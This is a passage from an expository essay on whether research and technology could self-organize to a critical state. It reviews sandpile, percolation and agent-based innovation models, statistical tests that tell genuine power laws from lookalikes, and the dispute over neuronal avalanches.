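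Both models are self-organized, but they have different implications for a runaway. In the branching version, moderately large cascades lower R before it rises far above 1. In the sweeping version, only a system-wide event lowers R, so a record covering only the years between two such events would look calm and support the wrong forecast.

### Stopping at the edge of stability

Sand reaches its critical slope from below, by piling up. A system can also approach its critical point from the unstable side and stop as soon as it becomes stable. Bouchaud illustrates this with the generalized Lotka–Volterra model, in which each of many species has its own growth rate and also helps or harms the others. Solving the equations for a balance among all the species usually gives some of them negative populations, which is impossible, so some species must die out. Extinctions continue until the remaining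 species can coexist.

Because nothing pushes the community any further, it ends up barely stable. A disturbance fades very slowly, as a cascade does when R is just below 1. A small change in the growth rate of one species can cause a wave of extinctions, after which the survivors form another barely stable community. Many optimization problems behave the same way. A search procedure stops at the first solution it cannot improve on, and such solutions are often barely stable.

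This mechanism works without a balance between addition and loss, which makes it attractive for technology. The species would be methods or products, some supporting one another and others competing, and obsolete methods would die out. But Bouchaud's result holds when the effects between any two species are symmetric, and technologies often depend on one another in only one direction. A modern laboratory, for example, needs electricity from a power station that does not need the laboratory. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (Bouchaud, 2026) describes endless oscillation or chaos as the typical outcome in large systems with such one-sided effects, so a community of technologies might never settle.

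### What would play each part in research

*Sandpiles and absorbing-state phase transitions* opens with a joke that new ideas have slowly driven avalanches of papers about self-organized criticality. To take the comparison seriously, we have to say what corresponds to the grains, the table they fall on and its edge. The following table lists some candidates for the four conditions that the sandpile and the self-organized branching process share.

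| Condition | In the sandpile | Possible counterpart in research |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A square topples at four grains | A problem becomes solvable once enough tools and results exist |
| Slow driving | Grains arrive one at a time, between cascades | Funding, new instruments and ideas from other fields |
| Loss | Grains fall off the edge | Exhausted ideas, obsolete methods and attention that moves elsewhere |
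| Restoring feedback | Large cascades empty the pile, and quiet periods refill it | Large cascades use up the easy follow-ups, and quiet periods let new ones accumulate |

The threshold is the easiest to accept. Many inventions need several components, and the arrival of the last one can make a long-standing problem solvable, much as the fourth grain makes a square topple. Exhaustion is also a plausible form of loss. Researchers find the most obvious consequences of a productive idea first, and each result leaves fewer obvious ones to find. This would lower R most after the largest cascades, as the feedback requires.

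Slow driving is more doubtful. In the sandpile, no grain arrives while a cascade is running. In research, funding continues all the time, and a breakthrough tends to attract more money and people to its field. Driving then speeds up during a cascade, when the theory requires it to stop or at least stay slow. Funders could act as a restoring force if they moved money from crowded fields to quiet ones, but funders who follow success do the opposite and raise R when it is already high.

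The feedback that should raise R during quiet periods has a similar problem. A sandpile refills automatically because grains keep arriving even when there are no avalanches. A quiet research field may instead lose students, grants and eventually experts, so its R could keep falling. Tools developed elsewhere might revive it, as faster computers have revived some old methods, but a quieter field won't necessarily get more of them.

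The conservation of grains is one of two features of the sandpile that have no clear counterpart in research. Marković and Gros call local conservation necessary for true criticality in sandpile models. The branching process with internal losses shows why this is so, because any loss within the system keeps R below 1. Ideas are not conserved, because someone who passes on an idea still has it. Researchers' attention is closer to being conserved, since a person who moves to a new topic leaves an old one. But a toppling would then be people leaving a crowded topic for neighbouring ones, rather than one idea leading to another. Attention would also not be conserved if AI systems did the research, because they can be copied.

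A field of research also lacks an obvious edge. In the sandpile, nearly all the loss happens at the edge, and the distance to it sets the cutoff. Dickman and colleagues point out that loss can also occur everywhere, provided it is extremely rare. Ideas that researchers forget, keep secret or never publish would be losses of this type, but there is little reason to expect them to be rare.

A forest-fire model may fit research better than the sandpile does. Trees grow at random on empty sites, lightning occasionally sets one alight, and fire spreads to every neighbouring tree. A burnt site cannot burn again until a new tree has grown, just as researchers can make a discovery only once but new opportunities can appear near it. Trees are not conserved, so the model avoids one of the difficulties above. But it needs two slow rates instead of one, because trees must grow slowly compared with the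 spread of a fire, and lightning must be rare even compared with the growth of trees. For research, this would mean that opportunities accumulate much faster than new lines of work begin, and that both are slow compared with following up a discovery.

Even then, criticality is not guaranteed. Watkins and colleagues propose that three ingredients are enough to produce it: threshold-like interactions, activity that comes in avalanches, and driving much slower than the avalanches. They add that the list may be incomplete, partly because the forest-fire model lacks the power-law scaling physicists first attributed to it. Finding a plausible counterpart in research for every ingredient would therefore show only that self-organized criticality could occur there. Even for the economic models of this kind, Bouchaud concedes that the data have not clearly confirmed any precise prediction.

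The candidate feedbacks also differ in speed. Some, such as grant programmes, careers and regulations, might be too slow for research done by AI. Exhaustion of opportunities would keep pace with faster research, because each new result immediately removes an opportunity.

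## Simulated economies that reach a critical state

Sandpile rules fit technology only loosely, so since the late 1990s several economists and physicists have simulated economies in which firms upgrade, search and imitate one another. Some of these economies produce cascades whose sizes follow a power law. This result means more if the power law emerges from simpler rules instead of being built into the assumptions, and if it still holds when the parameters change.

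### Upgrades that spread between neighbours

Arenas, Díaz-Guilera and colleagues (1999), in *Self-organized criticality in evolutionary systems with local interaction*, place agents in a ring. Each agent, for example a firm, has a technology level and works with its two neighbours. A higher level is more productive, but partners at different levels waste resources, as two offices do when they cannot open each other's files. From each partnership, an agent at level a with a partner at level b receives

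a − k₁(1 − e^(−(a−b))) if it is ahead, or

a − k₂(1 − e^(−(b−a))) if it is behind.

The cost of a mismatch grows with the gap, up to a maximum of k₁ for the agent ahead and k₂ for the agent behind.

From time to time, one random agent raises its level by a random amount between 0 and 1. This seeds a cascade in which its neighbours decide whether to keep their own level or copy a neighbour's, then their neighbours do the same, until no agent changes its level. The size of the cascade is the number of agents that changed level.

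Suppose all agents are at the same level except one, which is ahead by Δ. A neighbour that copies it gains Δ in each of its two partnerships. The neighbour also stops being too backward on one side, but becomes too advanced on the other. Copying pays if

2Δ > k(1 − e^(−Δ)), where k = k₁ − k₂.

The outcome here depends only on k, the extra cost of being too advanced rather than too backward. If the first neighbour gains by copying, the next one does too, because it faces the same choice, and the upgrade spreads around the whole ring. Solving for Δ gives the lead an agent needs before others follow.

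| k | Lead needed | Simulated cascades |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | None | Every cascade includes all agents |
| 3 | 0.87 | Sizes vary, without a clear power law |
| 3.5 | 1.25 | Power law |
| 6 | 2.82 | Power law, with a larger share of small cascades |
| 30 | 15 | Power law starts to give way to an exponential fall |

At k = 4, an agent needs a lead of 1.59 before its neighbours copy it, which is more than any single upgrade provides. An agent that moves up by 0.8 gets no followers. If a second upgrade of 0.9 later takes it to 1.7, its neighbours copy it, and their neighbours copy them. The cascade stops at a group of agents that have already risen to 0.3, for example, because the gap there is only 1.4. Earlier upgrades, including those that nobody followed, determine how far the next cascade goes, much as earlier grains do in a sandpile.

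The power law held for k between about 3.5 and 30, so k does not need precise tuning. At k = 4, the power law was the same for populations from 1,024 to 32,768. The model is self-organizing in that differences between agents' levels settled around a long-run average on their own. But the exponent changes with k, so the model does not predict a single value to compare with the 3/2 of a branching process.

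Arenas and colleagues found similar behaviour on a two-dimensional grid and on networks where a few links connect distant agents. But if every agent works with every other, the power law disappears, and upgrades build up until one cascade runs through the entire population. Critical behaviour in this model therefore depends on agents having only a few partners.

It also depends on two assumptions. The first is slow driving, which means that no new upgrade arrives until the previous cascade has ended. The second is that agents never drop below the level of their own last upgrade, even if nobody follows them. Without this rule, an agent alone at a higher level would usually go back. A ring of agents that started level would then never advance if k were above 3.16, because no single upgrade could spread through it, and the whole power-law range lies above that value. Arenas and colleagues justify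 the rule by supposing that innovators stay optimistic that others will catch up. That might suit a firm with large reserves better than one that must soon make a profit.

### Where technology advances fastest

In *Self-organized evolution in socio-economic environments*, Arenas, Díaz-Guilera and colleagues report that technology in this model advances fastest near the edge of the critical range. They measure progress as the total rise in technology levels divided by the total number of moves. When k is at most 2, everyone moves together and each move gains 0.5 on average, the size of an average upgrade. When k is very large, everyone moves alone and the average gain is again 0.5. The average gain is larger in between and peaks at k between 3 and 4. It climbs to its long-run value from any starting state.

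In the critical range, each agent rises further in a larger cascade. The total rise grows roughly as the 1.2th power of the number of agents taking part, so in a cascade 100 times larger, each agent rises about 2.5 times as far. Agents that wait can skip several intermediate versions and pay for only one change. The peak is at the lower edge of the critical range because large cascades are most common there.

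The same relation explains why large populations do better. If the frequency of cascades of size s falls as s^(−γ), the average rise per cascade is proportional to the sum of s^1.2 × s^(−γ), and the average number of moves to the sum of s × s^(−γ). When γ is below 2, the largest cascades dominate both sums. Since a cascade can include up to all n agents in the population, the gain per move grows as n^0.2, or about 15% for each doubling of the population. This derivation assumes the power laws found in the simulations and does not explain them.

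But gain per move measures efficiency more than speed. As Arenas and colleagues point out, the two coincide if a fixed budget limits how many moves agents can make in each period. If new ideas are the scarce resource, we should count progress per upgrade, and by that measure the fully synchronized ring is the fastest. Copying never takes an agent above the best level among its neighbours, so only upgrades can raise the highest level in the ring. Each upgrade raises it by the full amount when all agents are level, but when levels differ, many upgrades go to agents far behind the leader and do not raise it at all. Since the differences between agents stop growing, the average level cannot rise faster than the highest level in the long run.

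This weakens Arenas and colleagues' suggestion that if organizations with different values of k competed, those near the edge of the critical range would tend to survive. Such competition would tune k without a designer. However, they keep k fixed in their simulations, and selection would favour the critical range only where the cost of adoption was the main constraint.

The model also covers only part of what a theory of innovation needs, because its cascades consist of firms adopting existing technology, and no adoption makes a new invention more likely. *Cellular automata for the spreading of technologies in socio-economic systems* (2008) describes a related model with no innovation, in which agents that start at random levels can still form clusters at the same level and progress overall. Waves of adoption could therefore be critical even if inventions never triggered one another.

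### Discoveries that suddenly connect

Percolation theory offers a way to model invention. It was developed for problems such as water seeping through porous ground, which it represents as a grid of sites that are each open or blocked. On a large square grid where water can move in four directions, the water almost never gets through if fewer than 59.3% of sites are open, and almost always does if more are. Gerald Silverberg proposed a model of innovation based on percolation and self-organized criticality in *The discrete charm of the bourgeoisie* (2002). Silverberg and Verspagen then simulated a grid of technologies in *A Percolation Model of Innovation in Complex Technology* (2002).

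Each column of the grid is a type of technology, with related types side by side, and each row is a level of performance. Each site has a fixed probability of being possible. At the start, only the bottom row is in use. The best-practice frontier consists of the highest usable site in each column, and firms search at random within a certain radius of this frontier.

A discovery becomes usable only once an unbroken chain of other discoveries connects it to the bottom row. Mustillo (2026), in *Building a FAIR, linked, and open data ecosystem*, gives the example of the battery, which existed long before anyone combined it with the bicycle to make an electric bike.

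In the small grid below, `#` is an impossible site, `.` an undiscovered one, `*` an isolated discovery and `o` a usable technology. Firms search up to three rows above the frontier, and they have just found the second site from the left in the second row from the bottom:

```
. * * # .        . o o # .
. * # * .   →    . o # * .
# . . # .        # o . # .
o o o o o        o o o o o
```

This one discovery connects three earlier ones to the bottom row, so four technologies become usable at once and the frontier rises by three levels in two columns. The discovery on the right is still unconnected. If firms had made the same discoveries from the bottom up, the second column would have risen one level at a time.

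The new discovery did not cause the three earlier ones, so the frontier can make a large jump without a large cascade in which each idea leads to the next. Discoveries do trigger others in the model, but this happens afterwards, when firms search from the new frontier and reach sites that were previously too far away. A heavy-tailed distribution of jumps is therefore weak evidence about R, since much of a jump's size may come from discoveries that had already been made.

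Firms that search only a small radius can get stuck below impossible sites, which stops progress. As the radius grows, this happens less often, and the average rate of innovation rises until it reaches a plateau.

Innovation sizes in the simulations had a heavy tail. When the share of possible sites was near the critical value, the tail resembled a power law with infinite variance, which means a density exponent below 3. Silverberg and Verspagen found that a lognormal distribution fitted better when the share was higher. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, so very large values are common but eventually become rarer than under any power law.

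Local search and the need for connections make innovation uneven, but they produce a power law only when the share of technologies that are possible is at its critical value. Nothing in the model moves the share towards that value, so this first version is not self-organized.

Mustillo's simplified version scatters discoveries at random over a grid from the start and measures what share of them connect to the bottom row. When 55% of sites were discoveries and each site had four neighbours, the connected share averaged 12.9%. When half the sites had eight neighbours instead, it rose to 90.9%. Extra connections lower the critical density, which is only about 41% if every site has eight neighbours. Adding them can therefore move a grid from just below its critical point to far above it without any new discoveries.

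Near the critical point, chance also affects the results. At 60% density with four neighbours, the connected share ranged from about 12% to 85% over 100 runs with identical settings. Mustillo uses the model to argue that political scientists should collaborate more with computer scientists, but presents it only as an aid to thinking, not as a measurement of any real field.

### Firms that move to where progress is fastest

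The next version of the model removes the need to choose a critical share of possible sites. Silverberg and Verspagen (2005), in *Self-organization of R&D search in complex technology spaces*, give each site a difficulty drawn at random from a lognormal distribution, instead of making it either possible or impossible. Firms that innovate successfully receive larger research budgets. In one set of simulations, each firm stays in its own part of the grid. In the other, firms tend to move to the nearby region where recent progress has been fastest.

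When firms stayed put, innovation sizes were approximately lognormal, without a fat tail. When firms could move, the distribution was much more uneven and followed a power law over at least a hundredfold range of sizes. Mobile firms soon formed clusters, and the degree of clustering then fluctuated around a high level. Budgets grew with success in both cases, so budget growth alone cannot explain the fat tail, and the movement of firms must be essential to it.

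Silverberg and Verspagen conclude that firms' self-organization leads to self-organized criticality. Their strongest evidence is that the power law did not need fine tuning. They originally reported a slope of almost exactly one for all parameter settings, but by 2007 they claimed only a slope around one over a wide range of settings. Even the weaker claim is a clear advance on the first model, whose power law appeared only near one parameter value.

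Still, several explanations could fit the slope alone. A slope of one on a cumulative or rank plot corresponds to a density exponent of 2, whereas simple critical cascades have an exponent of 3/2. Either a sweep or a mixture of cascades with different values of R could produce an exponent of 2.

The model's feedback also differs from the sandpile's. Firms that follow recent success increase research where it is already productive, which probably raises R when it is already high. Very large innovations might occur simply because so much research is happening in one place. Something must eventually limit the crowding, perhaps a region of unusually difficult sites, and this could act as the restoring force that self-organized criticality needs. One could test this by tracing which innovations made others possible, estimating R from these links, and checking whether R returns to 1 after a disturbance,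 since a size distribution alone can't show whether it does.

Findings on how movement affects the speed of progress were less consistent than findings on how it affects sizes. In the 2005 results, moving firms innovated faster than fixed ones only if technologies were easy enough on average or varied enough in difficulty. By 2007 Silverberg and Verspagen had found that moving firms always innovated faster, but how much faster depended in a complicated way on how far they searched and how quickly they moved.

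### Innovation waves between sectors

*Innovation Waves, Self-organised Criticality and Technological Convergence* (Andergassen, Nardini and Ricottilli, 2003) models something closer to a cascade of inventions. In each sector of its economy, one leading firm innovates and the others imitate it. Each leader learns from the leaders of a limited number of related sectors. Some techniques are too complex to learn at once, so a leader can use them only after collecting many pieces of information. The last piece acts like the fourth grain in the sandpile, because it leads to an innovation that other sectors can then learn from.

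Such waves can spread further when information passes more reliably between leaders. Andergassen and colleagues set the average probability that it passes at 1 − α/J, where J is the number of sectors and α is the number of sectors below which no useful information gets through. If α is 10, the probability is 50% in an economy with 20 sectors and 99% in one with 1,000. They argue that a more specialized economy has more shared knowledge and more opportunities to learn.

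This is an assumption about the world, not a result of the model. It also provides one of the conditions that research otherwise seems to lack, because it makes losses inside the system vanish as the economy grows. In the self-organized branching process with internal losses, R settled below 1 by exactly the fraction lost. If the same rule applied here, R would be 0.5 with 20 sectors and 0.99 with 1,000. The cutoff would be a few innovations in the first economy and about 20,000 in the second, so only the number of sectors would limit the size of waves in the second. The critical state would then persist through many changes of detail, but not in an economy with few sectors or a large fixed loss of information.

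Andergassen and colleagues also include a limit on innovation waves. Imitators compete away the leaders' extra profits, leaving less money for further research. This could lower R after a burst of innovation, but only as fast as imitators could catch up.

### A sandpile fitted to supply chains

Most of these models make little use of data. *Sandpile Economics* (Vallarino, 2026) is a recent exception, although it concerns economic crises and not innovation. Its central quantity is the curvature of the supplier network, which is more negative where an industry has fewer alternatives if a supplier fails. A car factory that needs specially made steel parts is more exposed than a builder who can buy sand from dozens of quarries. Vallarino argues that competition favors cheap, specialized suppliers and so gradually removes the spare connections that would stop a crisis from spreading.

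In the model, industries accumulate financial stress, and an industry that exceeds a threshold passes the excess to its customers. Vallarino tests the model on input-output data for 56 industries in about 40 countries from 2000 to 2014. The sizes of annual falls in output had a density exponent of 1.51 among the most fragile quarter of industries and 2.14 among the most resilient. Large falls were thus relatively more common where suppliers were harder to replace, as the theory predicts.

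The evidence for criticality is much weaker. Outside shocks in the model follow a power law by assumption, and the simulation draws them from one with an exponent parameter of 1.83, estimated from the falls in output. The simulated cascades have an exponent of 1.79, but this agreement cannot show that the network generated the heavy tail, because the shocks already had one. Vallarino's proof even treats the cascades as subcritical (R is below 1), so its power law comes from the heavy-tailed shocks.

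The formulas do not fit the measurements either. Vallarino gives the exponent of cascade sizes as

1 + β / [(1 − ρ)(1 + |κ|dL)],

where β describes the tail of the shocks, κ is the average curvature, d is the average distance between industries, and ρ and L measure how strongly industries depend on one another. The stated values are β = 1.83, ρ = 0.612, κ = −24.13, d = 4.21 and L = 2.85. They give an exponent of about 1.02, whereas the reported theoretical value is 1.83. The formula for R, which is ρe^(|κ|dL), gives a value below 1 only if the curvature is weaker than about −0.04. With the measured curvature, R would be astronomically large.

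Vallarino also looks for cascades directly, by grouping large falls in output in the same country within two years. The sizes of the 5,253 groups had an exponent of 1.62, close to 3/2. But a national recession that hit many industries at once would look the same as a failure spreading from one industry to another. A group can contain at most 56 industries, which leaves a narrow range for testing a power law.

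Average curvature became more negative throughout the period, from −21 in 2000 to −27 in 2014, and the 2008 financial crisis did not reverse the trend. In a self-organized critical system, large cascades should push the system back towards stability, so a steady drift even through a major crisis looks more like a sweep. Vallarino claims only that supply networks are structurally similar to the sandpile model, not that they literally follow it.

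### From possible to actual

A single working simulation is enough to show that technology could organize itself to a critical state. In the model by Arenas and colleagues, agents on a ring adopt technologies and reach such a state over a wide range of costs, without anyone coordinating them. The evidence for invention is less complete. Silverberg and Verspagen's model with moving firms produces a robust power law, but there is no direct demonstration that R stays near 1.

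Whether any real economy behaves this way depends on quantities that the simulations take as given. To apply the result to a particular industry, one would need to know the cost of incompatibility there, because the same ring that is critical at k = 4 advances in perfect step at k = 2. One would also need to know whether cascades in that industry usually end before new ones begin. The simulations therefore show that self-organized criticality in innovation is possible, but not that it occurs. Finding a power law in real data would not show that it occurs either, since a percolation grid tuned by hand and a subcritical supply network with heavy-tailed shocks can also produce one.

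## How to tell criticality from other causes of power laws

Researchers usually look for a power law by plotting frequency against size on logarithmic axes. A power law forms a straight line whose slope gives the exponent. But other distributions can look nearly straight too, and several processes without a critical point produce genuine power laws. Researchers therefore need one set of tests to establish a power law and another to find its cause.

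### Straight lines on logarithmic plots

In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution. All three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes, even though an exponential has no heavy tail.

Even when the power law is real, a fitted line can give the wrong exponent. Newman generated a million numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, fitted a line to their histogram, and got 2.26, with a stated error of only 0.02. Ordinary line fitting gives a point based on one or two large events as much weight as a point based on thousands of small ones.

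Logarithmic size classes cause another error. Ramos (2018), in *Scale Invariant Avalanches*, explains that earthquake magnitudes are logarithmic classes, each covering a wider range of sizes than the last. Counting events per class therefore gives an exponent one lower than the density exponent. The same would happen if inventions were grouped into those worth one to ten million dollars, ten to a hundred million, and so on.

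### Testing for a power law

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman recommend a procedure that avoids fitting a line. It starts with maximum likelihood, which finds the exponent that makes the observed sizes most probable. For n events of sizes x₁, x₂ and so on, all above a lower bound x_min, the estimate is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min), with a standard error of about (α − 1)/√n.

Suppose five inventions earned 10, 12, 20, 45 and 300 million dollars, and the lower bound is 10 million. The natural logarithms of the earnings divided by the lower bound add up to 5.78, so the exponent is 1.86 with an error of 0.39. That is too imprecise to distinguish 1.5 from 2. Reducing the error to 0.05 for an exponent near 1.5 would take about 100 events.

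The lower bound is necessary because real data rarely follow a power law at small sizes. The procedure tries many bounds and, for each one, measures the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fitted power law. It keeps the bound where this gap is smallest. In simulations, this worked well with about 1,000 or more events above the bound.

The next step is a goodness-of-fit test. A computer generates thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fits a new power law to each, and measures the gap between the data and the fit. If at most a tenth of them have a larger gap than the real data, the power law is rejected. Passing means little in a small sample, since 100 values from a lognormal or an exponential typically pass too. The last step therefore compares the probability of the data under the power law with their probability under each alternative, and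 checks whether the difference could be due to chance.

The lognormal is the hardest alternative to exclude, because its slope on a log-log plot steepens very slowly. Suppose the natural logarithm of event size is normally distributed with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 2. About 8% of events above 15 then also exceed 150, and we can choose a power law that gives the same 8%. Out of 1,000 events above 15, the power law implies about seven above 1,500, and the lognormal about two. Events above 15,000 are 38 times as common under the power law, but the expected number in a sample of this size is below one under either curve. The choice between the two therefore depends heavily on a few extreme events, as does any forecast of still larger ones.

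Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test, but the case was truly convincing only for word frequencies in *Moby Dick*. The usual problem was that other distributions fitted about as well. Clauset and colleagues could rule out a lognormal distribution for only one set, the sizes of web downloads, which had also failed the power-law test. *Rah Power Laws* quotes a complaint by Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter that the "overwhelming majority" of reported power laws failed statistical testing, but that overstates the result, since most of the 24 sets passed.

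Marković and Gros think it is best to assume a power law when the data are not enough to identify a specific alternative, because a power law is the simplest description. This seems reasonable for summarizing data, but risky for predicting events larger than any recorded.

Failing a test for a pure power law is not strong evidence against criticality either. A near-critical system has a cutoff, so a large enough sample from it would fail the test. Earthquakes, forest fires and solar flares, all standard examples in the literature on self-organized criticality, fit a power law with a cutoff better than a pure one.

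### Power laws without a critical point

One of the simplest alternatives is exponential growth that stops at a random time. Reed and Hughes (2002), in *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes*, show how this produces a power law. Suppose that research fields start at size 1 and grow at a rate g, so that a field has size e^(gt) after t years. Each field also has a constant risk d of ending, so it lasts longer than t years with probability e^(−dt). To exceed size s, it has to last longer than ln(s)/g years. The probability of this is

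P(size > s) = e^(−d ln(s)/g) = s^(−d/g),

which is a power law with a density exponent of 1 + d/g. If fields grow by 10% a year and have a 5% annual risk of ending, the exponent is 1.5, the same as for critical cascades. The fields need not even end. If the number of fields grows by 5% a year, most are young at any given date, and a snapshot of their sizes has the same exponent.

*Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) points out that exponential relationships arise naturally in many processes, so combining two of them can explain a power law with few assumptions. *Thresholded Power Law Size Distributions of Instabilities in Astrophysics* (2015) applies the same argument to avalanches that grow exponentially until they saturate.

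Reed and Hughes extend the result to branching processes with R above 1. If R is 1.2 and an outside event has a 9% chance of stopping the cascade in each generation, the number of events in the last generation follows a power law with an exponent of about 1.5. A series of interrupted runaways could therefore look like a series of critical cascades.

Multiplicative growth, in which a firm's size changes each year by a random percentage, gives a different result. The logarithm of the firm's size is a sum of random steps, so firms of the same age have lognormal sizes. When ages vary as in the example above, sizes follow one power law among the largest firms and another among the smallest. Reed and Hughes found both power laws in the populations of 19,399 American places. A critical cascade lacks the second power law at small sizes, so the lower end of a distribution can also help distinguish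 the two causes.

In cumulative advantage, items gain in proportion to what they already have. Newman describes a version in which each new paper adds m citations, and an existing paper with k citations receives a share proportional to k + c. The constant c lets uncited papers gain citations. The resulting exponent, 2 + c/m, is always above 2, so this version cannot explain an exponent of 1.5. Newman considers it the most widely accepted theory for citations. It explains how papers become popular, not whether one discovery leads to another.

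A threshold applied to random fluctuations can also produce apparent cascades. Suppose a gambler wins or loses one pound on each toss of a fair coin. The gambler first returns to the starting sum after two tosses with probability 1/2, after four with probability 1/8 and after six with probability 1/16. Newman shows that for long times this probability falls as T^(−3/2). If a boom in patenting is defined as a period above some level, the durations of booms could therefore follow a power law even if the patenting rate only drifted at random. *Can Power-Law Scaling and Neuronal Avalanches Arise from Stochastic Dynamics?* (Touboul and Destexhe, 2010) found that the heights of peaks in simulated noise also looked like a power law on logarithmic axes, although an exponential fitted them at least as well.

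Researchers can choose between these mechanisms by measuring the quantities each one depends on. *Predicted and Verified Deviations from Zipf's law in Ecology of Competing Products* (2011) recommends measuring rates of growth, birth and death directly, then checking whether they predict the observed exponent. In the research fields example, growth of 10% and a risk of 5% would predict an exponent of 1.5. If the exponent stayed at 1.5 in fields with very different rates, that would be evidence against this explanation.

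### One cause behind many events

Events can also cluster because they share a cause. Suppose that 2,000 laboratories publish independently but depend on the same funding, which slowly rises and falls. Let λ be the average number of papers per week from all of them together. A week then has no papers with probability x = e^(−λ). A run of exactly T active weeks, with a silent week on each side, has probability x²(1 − x)^T. If λ spends about equal time at each level over a wide range, averaging over λ gives

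∫ e^(−2λ) (1 − e^(−λ))^T dλ = ∫ x(1 − x)^T dx = 1/[(T + 1)(T + 2)],

where λ runs from 0 to infinity and x from 0 to 1. For long runs this falls as T^(−2), the duration law of critical cascades. The share of runs that last at least T weeks is 2/(T + 1), almost the same as the 2/T for critical cascades. Yet no paper in the example triggers another, so R is 0.

This calculation follows one for neurons by Touboul and Destexhe (2015), in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*. They also simulated 2,000 independent units that shared a randomly fluctuating rate. The exponents were 1.47 for cascade sizes and 1.9 for durations, close to the 1.5 and 2 of critical branching. Both power laws passed the statistical tests, so fitting them more carefully would not reveal the mistake of inferring criticality.

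### Tests that go beyond size

A better test combines sizes with durations. Let τ be the density exponent for size and α the one for duration, and suppose that the average size of cascades lasting T generations grows as T^γ. A cascade should then last longer than T about as often as its size exceeds T^γ. The first probability falls as T^(−(α−1)) and the second as T^(−γ(τ−1)), so

γ = (α − 1)/(τ − 1).

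For critical branching, τ = 3/2 and α = 2 give γ = 2. In Touboul and Destexhe's independent units, the two exponents imply γ = 1.9, but the measured γ was 1.4.

The laboratories show why a shared cause makes γ too small. Runs of 10 weeks average 2.4 papers a week and runs of 100 weeks only 4.3, so the longer runs contain about 18 times as many papers. By comparison, a long critical cascade that lasts ten times longer is 100 times larger. But a system that isn't critical can also satisfy the relation, because the argument for it requires only a close link between size and duration. Failing the test is therefore more informative than passing it, unless all three exponents also match the theory.

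Cascades of different durations should also have the same average shape once researchers rescale their length and height. In critical branching this shape is a parabola. But cascades in the independent units also had a common shape, so passing this test does not rule out a shared cause.

In a third test, which has been applied to piles of rice, physicists check whether the cutoff keeps growing with the size of the system. Ramos instead checks whether the average cascade grows with the system. When the exponent is 3/2, the average is roughly the square root of the largest possible size, so it grows tenfold when that size grows 100-fold. When the exponent is 2, the average grows only logarithmically. This test can rule out an R well below 1, but it may also mislead, because Touboul and Destexhe found a growing cutoff in a simulated neural network that was not critical.

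A disturbance test confirmed that the network was not critical. The network recovered within milliseconds, while a critical system would recover very slowly. Historians of technology can rarely run such an experiment, but a sudden change in funding or regulation might serve as one.

### Measuring R directly

If records show which event triggered which, researchers can count each event's successors. Otherwise they can estimate R from total activity. If most events go unrecorded, comparing only neighbouring time steps gives an estimate that is much too low, because chance then determines much of each count.

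Wilting and Priesemann's correction estimates R from how fast the correlations fade as steps get further apart. In their simulation with R = 0.9, the correlation was only 0.047 for neighbouring steps, which implies about 0.042 for steps two apart and 0.038 for steps three apart. Each number is 0.9 times the one before, which is the correct R. The same method could in principle give a good estimate from a database with only a small random sample of inventions.

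Drift in the seeding rate causes the opposite error, and this correction can make it worse. Suppose every event is a seed, so R is 0, and seeds average 100 a month for ten years and 200 a month for the next ten. Busy months tend to follow busy months because they fall in the same decade. The correlation is about 0.94 between neighbouring months and nearly 0.85 between months a year apart. The simple method would put R at 0.94, and the corrected one at about 0.99.

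Hawkes models have the same weakness. In these models, each event temporarily raises the rate of later events, and fitting the model to the times of events gives an estimate of R. If the fit assumes a constant seeding rate, it attributes busy periods to triggering, even when a rise in the seeding rate caused them. Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette showed this by simulating independent events whose average rate changed from time to time. The fitted R was close to 1, although the true value was 0.

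Fitting each decade separately would solve the problem in the example above. But real seeding rates change more gradually, and a model that lets the rate follow every rise and fall will count triggered events as seeded and underestimate R. An independent measure of seeding, such as research budgets or the number of new researchers, would help more than a more flexible model.

### The dispute over the brain

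Neuroscientists have applied most of these tests. In slices and cultures of brain tissue, neurons fire in cascades separated by silence, and early studies found that cascade sizes followed a power law with an exponent close to 3/2. Tian and colleagues explain that this appealed to many researchers because theory suggests that a critical network transmits information well and responds to a wide range of stimuli. Changes in the strength of connections between neurons could also provide the feedback that self-organization needs.

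Awake brains are harder to study because their activity rarely stops. Researchers therefore often record the local field potential, a voltage reflecting the activity of many neurons, and treat large negative peaks as events. In 2010 Touboul and Destexhe analysed such recordings from awake cats. With a high threshold for peaks, cascade sizes looked like a power law on logarithmic axes, but with a low threshold they looked exponential. Positive peaks, which are unrelated to the firing of neurons, and negative peaks with randomly shuffled times gave similar plots. When Touboul and Destexhe defined size as the total height of the peaks, an exponential fitted better than a power law at both thresholds. When they counted peaks instead, the tests were inconclusive. Data from a simulated network known to be critical clearly passed the same tests, even with as few cascades as the cat recordings contained.

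*Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches* (Klaus, Yu and Plenz, 2011) reached the opposite conclusion with similarly strict methods. A power law fit the recordings better than the alternatives did, and the size of the largest cascades was limited only by the spatial extent of the recordings. *Avalanche Analysis from Multielectrode Ensemble Recordings* later examined the firing of up to 160 individual neurons in cats, monkeys and humans, and never found a clear power law. This doesn't rule out criticality, since 160 neurons are a tiny sample and unrecorded events can make one large cascade look like many small ones.

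Experiments on neuronal cultures added the other tests. According to Touboul and Destexhe, one experiment found avalanche exponents of 1.7 for size and 1.9 for duration, and a common average shape. *Statistical Evaluation of Waveform Collapse Reveals Scale-Free Properties of Neuronal Avalanches* reports a statistical test of the shape in further cultures, but gives a duration exponent close to 3/2, whereas critical branching predicts 2.

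Touboul and Destexhe's non-critical network, in which inhibition repeatedly silenced the activity, reproduced much of this. Its exponents were 1.42 and 2.11, and its cascades had a common shape. They attribute this to neurons in a large network behaving almost independently while sharing a fluctuating rate, like the laboratories with shared funding. The network failed the size–duration test badly, because its γ was 1.5 but its exponents implied 2.64. Touboul and Destexhe note that 1.5 agrees with measurements from the cultures. But the cultures' exponents imply about 1.3, so the cultures come much closer to passing than the network, and a shared rate may not be the whole explanation.

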